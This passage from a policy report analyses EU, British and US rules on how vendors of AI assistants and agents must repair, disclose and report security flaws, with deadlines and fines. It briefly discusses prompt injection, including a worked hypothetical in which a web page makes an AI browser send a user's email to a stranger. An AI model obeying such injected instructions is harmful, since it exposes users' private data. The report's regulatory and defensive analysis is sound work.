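Prompt injection will test this rule. Under the guidance, a manufacturer may have to change a product's design, functions or intended purpose if the available safeguards can't reduce a risk enough. A regulator could conclude that an agent should start with permission to read mail but not send it. The vendor could reply that no product is free of risk and that its agent asks before sending anything, but Yan's experiment on approval prompts weakens that reply.

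Technical standards will probably settle many such details. The first one supporting the CRA appeared on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. Once the EU formally cites a standard, manufacturers that follow it are presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

AI browsers may face closer examination than other assistants. The law lists browsers, internet-connected toys that talk and general-purpose assistants for smart homes as "important" products. Their makers need an outside assessment unless they fully apply suitable standards or certification schemes, in which case they can assess the products themselves. An assistant that contains a browser does not automatically count as an important product.

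A product put on the market before 11 December 2027 is exempt from these requirements unless its maker substantially modifies it. A security patch generally doesn't count as a substantial modification. Turning a chat app into an agent that can spend money probably would, because it changes the product's purpose and risks. AI vendors add features so often that few are likely to keep the exemption for long.

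### Repairs and public notice

The CRA will also require manufacturers to have a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact point for reports. AI vendors without a public reporting channel will have to create one if the law covers their products. The contact point can't consist only of automated tools. That should help users who notice something alarming but can't build a working attack, although the law doesn't guarantee them a useful answer.

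Manufacturers must repair vulnerabilities without delay and provide security updates free of charge. They must do so for at least five years, or for as long as people are likely to use the product if that is shorter. Once an update is available, they must publish:

- a description of the vulnerability and its severity
- its effects
- information that lets users identify the affected product
- clear help with fixing the problem

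The CRA requires manufacturers to publish information about the flaws they fix, though it doesn't specifically require a CVE. A manufacturer may delay publication if it can justify the delay on security grounds, but only until users have had a chance to install the update. Anthropic's silence about the flaw it repaired in Claude Desktop would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

The manufacturer need not publish how many people the flaw exposed or how long it had known about the flaw. The duty to publish also depends on a security update, so a manufacturer that rejects a report as expected behaviour need not publish anything. A regulator could still overrule that rejection, because the law defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, whether or not the manufacturer intended the behaviour.

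The law is less clear about repairs a vendor makes to the servers behind an app. The rule on delay refers to users applying a patch, and a server repair gives them nothing to apply. A vendor might therefore argue that it has not "made available" an update. That interpretation would hurt users whose data may already have leaked.

### Reporting attacks to the authorities

The duty already in force covers only "actively exploited" vulnerabilities, for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has broken into a system without the owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration doesn't qualify. According to TechTarget, the duty also excludes vulnerabilities that the maker patched before anyone exploited them.

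The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attack and a fuller notice within 72 hours. It sends a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. It submits the reports through one online platform to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national computer security incident response team, usually in the country of the manufacturer's main EU establishment.

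Manufacturers must also report severe incidents, such as a break-in that could put malicious code into a product, by the same early deadlines. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) explains that open-source stewards share the reporting duties to the extent that they are involved in developing a product.

These reports are not public. The receiving team normally passes them to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. According to the European Commission's web page on the reporting rules, *Cyber Resilience Act*, the team may hold them back in exceptional circumstances, and the Commission adopted detailed conditions for this in December 2025.

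After learning of the attack, the manufacturer must also inform the affected users, and where appropriate all users, and tell them how to protect themselves if they need to act. The law sets no deadline in hours for this notice, but if the manufacturer doesn't inform users in time, the national team may do so itself.

The reporting duty also applies to older products. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the duty continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product, and a customer's complaint or a press report can trigger the reporting deadline. Manufacturers do not have to search their past records for attacks.

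Wardle revealed the flaw in Muse's Mac app ten days after the EU's reporting duty began. Meta probably did not have to report the flaw to the EU, because no attack was known and Meta had launched Muse only in the United States.

Anyone may report a vulnerability in a covered product to a national team or ENISA, so a researcher whose report a vendor has refused can take it to them. The authorities must protect the information, but they don't have to publish it or order a repair.

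### British rules for connected devices

Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 covers consumer devices that can connect to the internet or to other devices. Its security requirements took effect on 29 April 2024. Each device must have its own default password or require the user to choose one. Manufacturers must also publish a contact for security reports, say when people who report flaws can expect a reply, and state how long the device will receive security updates, a period they can choose.

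The law covers phones, talking toys, smart speakers and camera glasses with an assistant. It excludes most laptops and desktop computers, as well as apps that people download themselves, so it doesn't cover ChatGPT or an AI browser on a laptop. The law also applies to software that comes with a covered device. If a phone sold in Britain has Perplexity's Comet preloaded, the phone's maker is responsible for meeting the requirements for it.

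The password rule addresses one weak default that attackers have often exploited, and an inspector can check it easily. But it would not have stopped Bondu from exposing children's chats through a portal that let in anyone with a Google account. The British law also doesn't require manufacturers to publish the flaws they have fixed.

### What the EU's AI Act adds

The AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to resist attacks such as tampered training data or inputs designed to cause mistakes, though these duties do not yet apply. When they do, a product that meets the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) can also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity rules, if its maker demonstrates this in its formal declaration.

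Few consumer assistants are likely to be high-risk under the AI Act. Companies regularly ask whether ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot is automatically high-risk because someone could use it for a sensitive task such as screening job applicants, according to DLA Piper (2026). The Act classifies systems largely by the purpose their provider intends, which suggests that these assistants are not automatically high-risk, but the Commission was still consulting on draft guidelines in July. A toy could be high-risk because, according to Inside Privacy, the class can include an AI system that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the law requires an outside assessment of that product.

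Separate rules already apply to the most capable general-purpose models. Their providers must protect the models against theft and attack, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. A serious incident is one that leads to harm such as a death, serious damage to property, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

Reporting a serious incident differs from disclosing a vulnerability in two ways. First, a serious incident requires harm, so a flaw that could expose a million mailboxes does not count until it causes harm. Fatal advice from a model may count even if there is no security flaw. Second, the report goes to a regulator, and the vendor has no general duty to tell the assistant's users.

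### What American law reaches

The United States has no general law that makes vendors publish vulnerabilities in consumer software. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can, however, act against unfair or deceptive practices. A company deceives customers if it promises security it doesn't provide. Poor security can be unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefits. Codeway's users could not see the database rules that exposed their chats, so they couldn't reasonably avoid the risk.

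The FTC has used these powers against weak defaults. In 2016 it settled a case with ASUS, whose home routers had a file-sharing feature that opened people's storage drives to the internet by default. Intruders had reached thousands of drives. ASUS agreed to run an independently audited security programme and to tell customers about updates and other ways to protect themselves. The settlement bound only ASUS, but the FTC's reasoning could also apply to an AI agent that exposes its owner's files.

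In 2025, the FTC used the same law against Workado, accusing it of advertising its AI-text detector as 98% accurate when tests put it at 53% on general content. The settlement required the company to email eligible customers about the FTC's order. The case was about accuracy, so it leaves open how the FTC would treat an undisclosed flaw in an AI assistant.

All 50 states require companies to notify people after certain data breaches. Since January 2026, California has generally required notice within 30 days of discovering a breach. Most state laws apply when an unauthorised person obtains specified information, such as a name together with a Social Security or bank account number. They may not cover private chats, however revealing, and they usually don't require notice of a vulnerability that nobody has exploited.

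### One flaw under each law

Suppose a researcher finds that a web page can make an installed AI browser send the user's email to a stranger. She demonstrates the flaw on her own test accounts and reports it privately to the vendor. The vendor finds no attacks that used the flaw and releases a fix a week later.

| Law | What the vendor must tell users about the flaw |
|---|---|
| CRA, today | Nothing, because no malicious actor has exploited it |
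| CRA, for a browser first released after 11 December 2027 | What the flaw was, its effects and severity, which versions had it and how to fix it |
| British device law | Nothing, if the user downloaded the browser |
| EU AI Act | Nothing, because nobody came to harm |
| EU and British data-protection law | Nothing, because no user's personal data leaked |
| US state breach laws | Nothing, for the same reason |
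| US consumer protection law | No automatic notice, but the vendor must not mislead users about security |

In all three places, today's rules therefore let the vendor fix the browser without disclosing the flaw. Whether users hear about it then depends on the researcher.

Suppose the vendor learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 7 December 2026 that a criminal has used the flaw to steal a French customer's email. The CRA requires an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notice by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If the vendor releases a fix on 14 December, the final report is due by 28 December. The vendor must also inform affected users. Data-protection law separately requires it to tell the customer if the theft puts her at high risk. An American victim might be entitled to notice under state law, depending on what the emails contained.

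A single confirmed attack changes a vendor's duties, even though the flaw is the same. Reporting also depends on whether the vendor can detect attacks, because it can't report one it never notices.

### Enforcement so far

The EU's reporting platform was live by 14 September, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026). No figures on the reports it has received appear to be public, so the public cannot tell whether any concerned an AI assistant. ENISA's first report on trends and the Commission's review of the platform are both due by September 2028.

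The maximum fine for breaking the CRA's main rules is €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline. Consumer groups can bring collective actions from December 2027.

The European Parliament and Council also gave national authorities the power to run "sweeps", in which they check a whole category of products at once and may buy samples under a false identity. A sweep of AI assistants could provide an estimate of how common weak defaults are, which the known cases can't. The coordinator publishes the combined results only "where appropriate".

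### Whether vendors should have to publish

The main argument for requiring vendors to publish flaws is that it would help buyers compare products. If every vendor has to publish, honest ones no longer look worse than competitors that would otherwise stay silent. EU legislators gave users' poor access to information as one reason for the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA).

A legal duty also changes the vendor's calculation in the earlier worked model. For the installed assistant, the model assumed a 10% chance of exposure, a $10 million loss if exposed and a $2 million cost of publishing. If the vendor would also be fined *F* million dollars when caught, it does better to publish when 0.1 × (10 + *F*) > 2, which means a fine above $10 million. The hosted assistant had only a 2% chance of exposure, so the fine would have to exceed $90 million. The CRA's maximum fine exceeds $90 million for a company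 with a turnover above $3.6 billion, but regulators might not impose the maximum, and the law generally doesn't cover assistants that people use only on the web.

Opponents worry most that attackers will use the published details against people who have not updated. The CRA partly addresses this concern by requiring publication only after a fix exists and allowing a justified delay, but it can't protect people who never update.

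In October 2023, while the CRA was still under negotiation, dozens of security experts signed an open letter against making vendors report unpatched vulnerabilities to governments so quickly. They feared that a store of such reports would attract hackers and that governments might use the information for spying. The final law includes security rules for the reporting platform and lets vendors request a delay before reports are shared more widely, but the authorities can still learn of a flaw before a patch exists. These concerns don't apply to telling the public about flaws that vendors have already fixed.

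Mandatory publication could also produce more notices than people can use, as OpenClaw's voluntary advisories probably did. A vendor might comply with the law by posting a technical list that no ordinary user reads. But the CRA requires "clear and accessible" help, and regulators could make vendors show urgent warnings inside the assistant and list minor fixes in a public log.

If vendors only have to report the flaws and attacks they know about, they may have a reason not to look for them. A company that keeps poor logs may miss attacks it would otherwise have to report. Vendors may also be more willing to call a flaw expected behaviour if accepting it means having to publish it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires regular security testing and, where applicable, records of activity such as access to data, which should limit the first problem. Limiting the second will depend on whether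 regulators examine the flaw reports that vendors reject.

On balance, the case for requiring vendors to publish flaws after repairing them is strong for installed assistants, because users have to act and the delay clause addresses the most obvious danger. The case is narrower for hosted assistants, and strongest where users can still protect themselves, such as by deleting a planted memory or changing a password that may have leaked.
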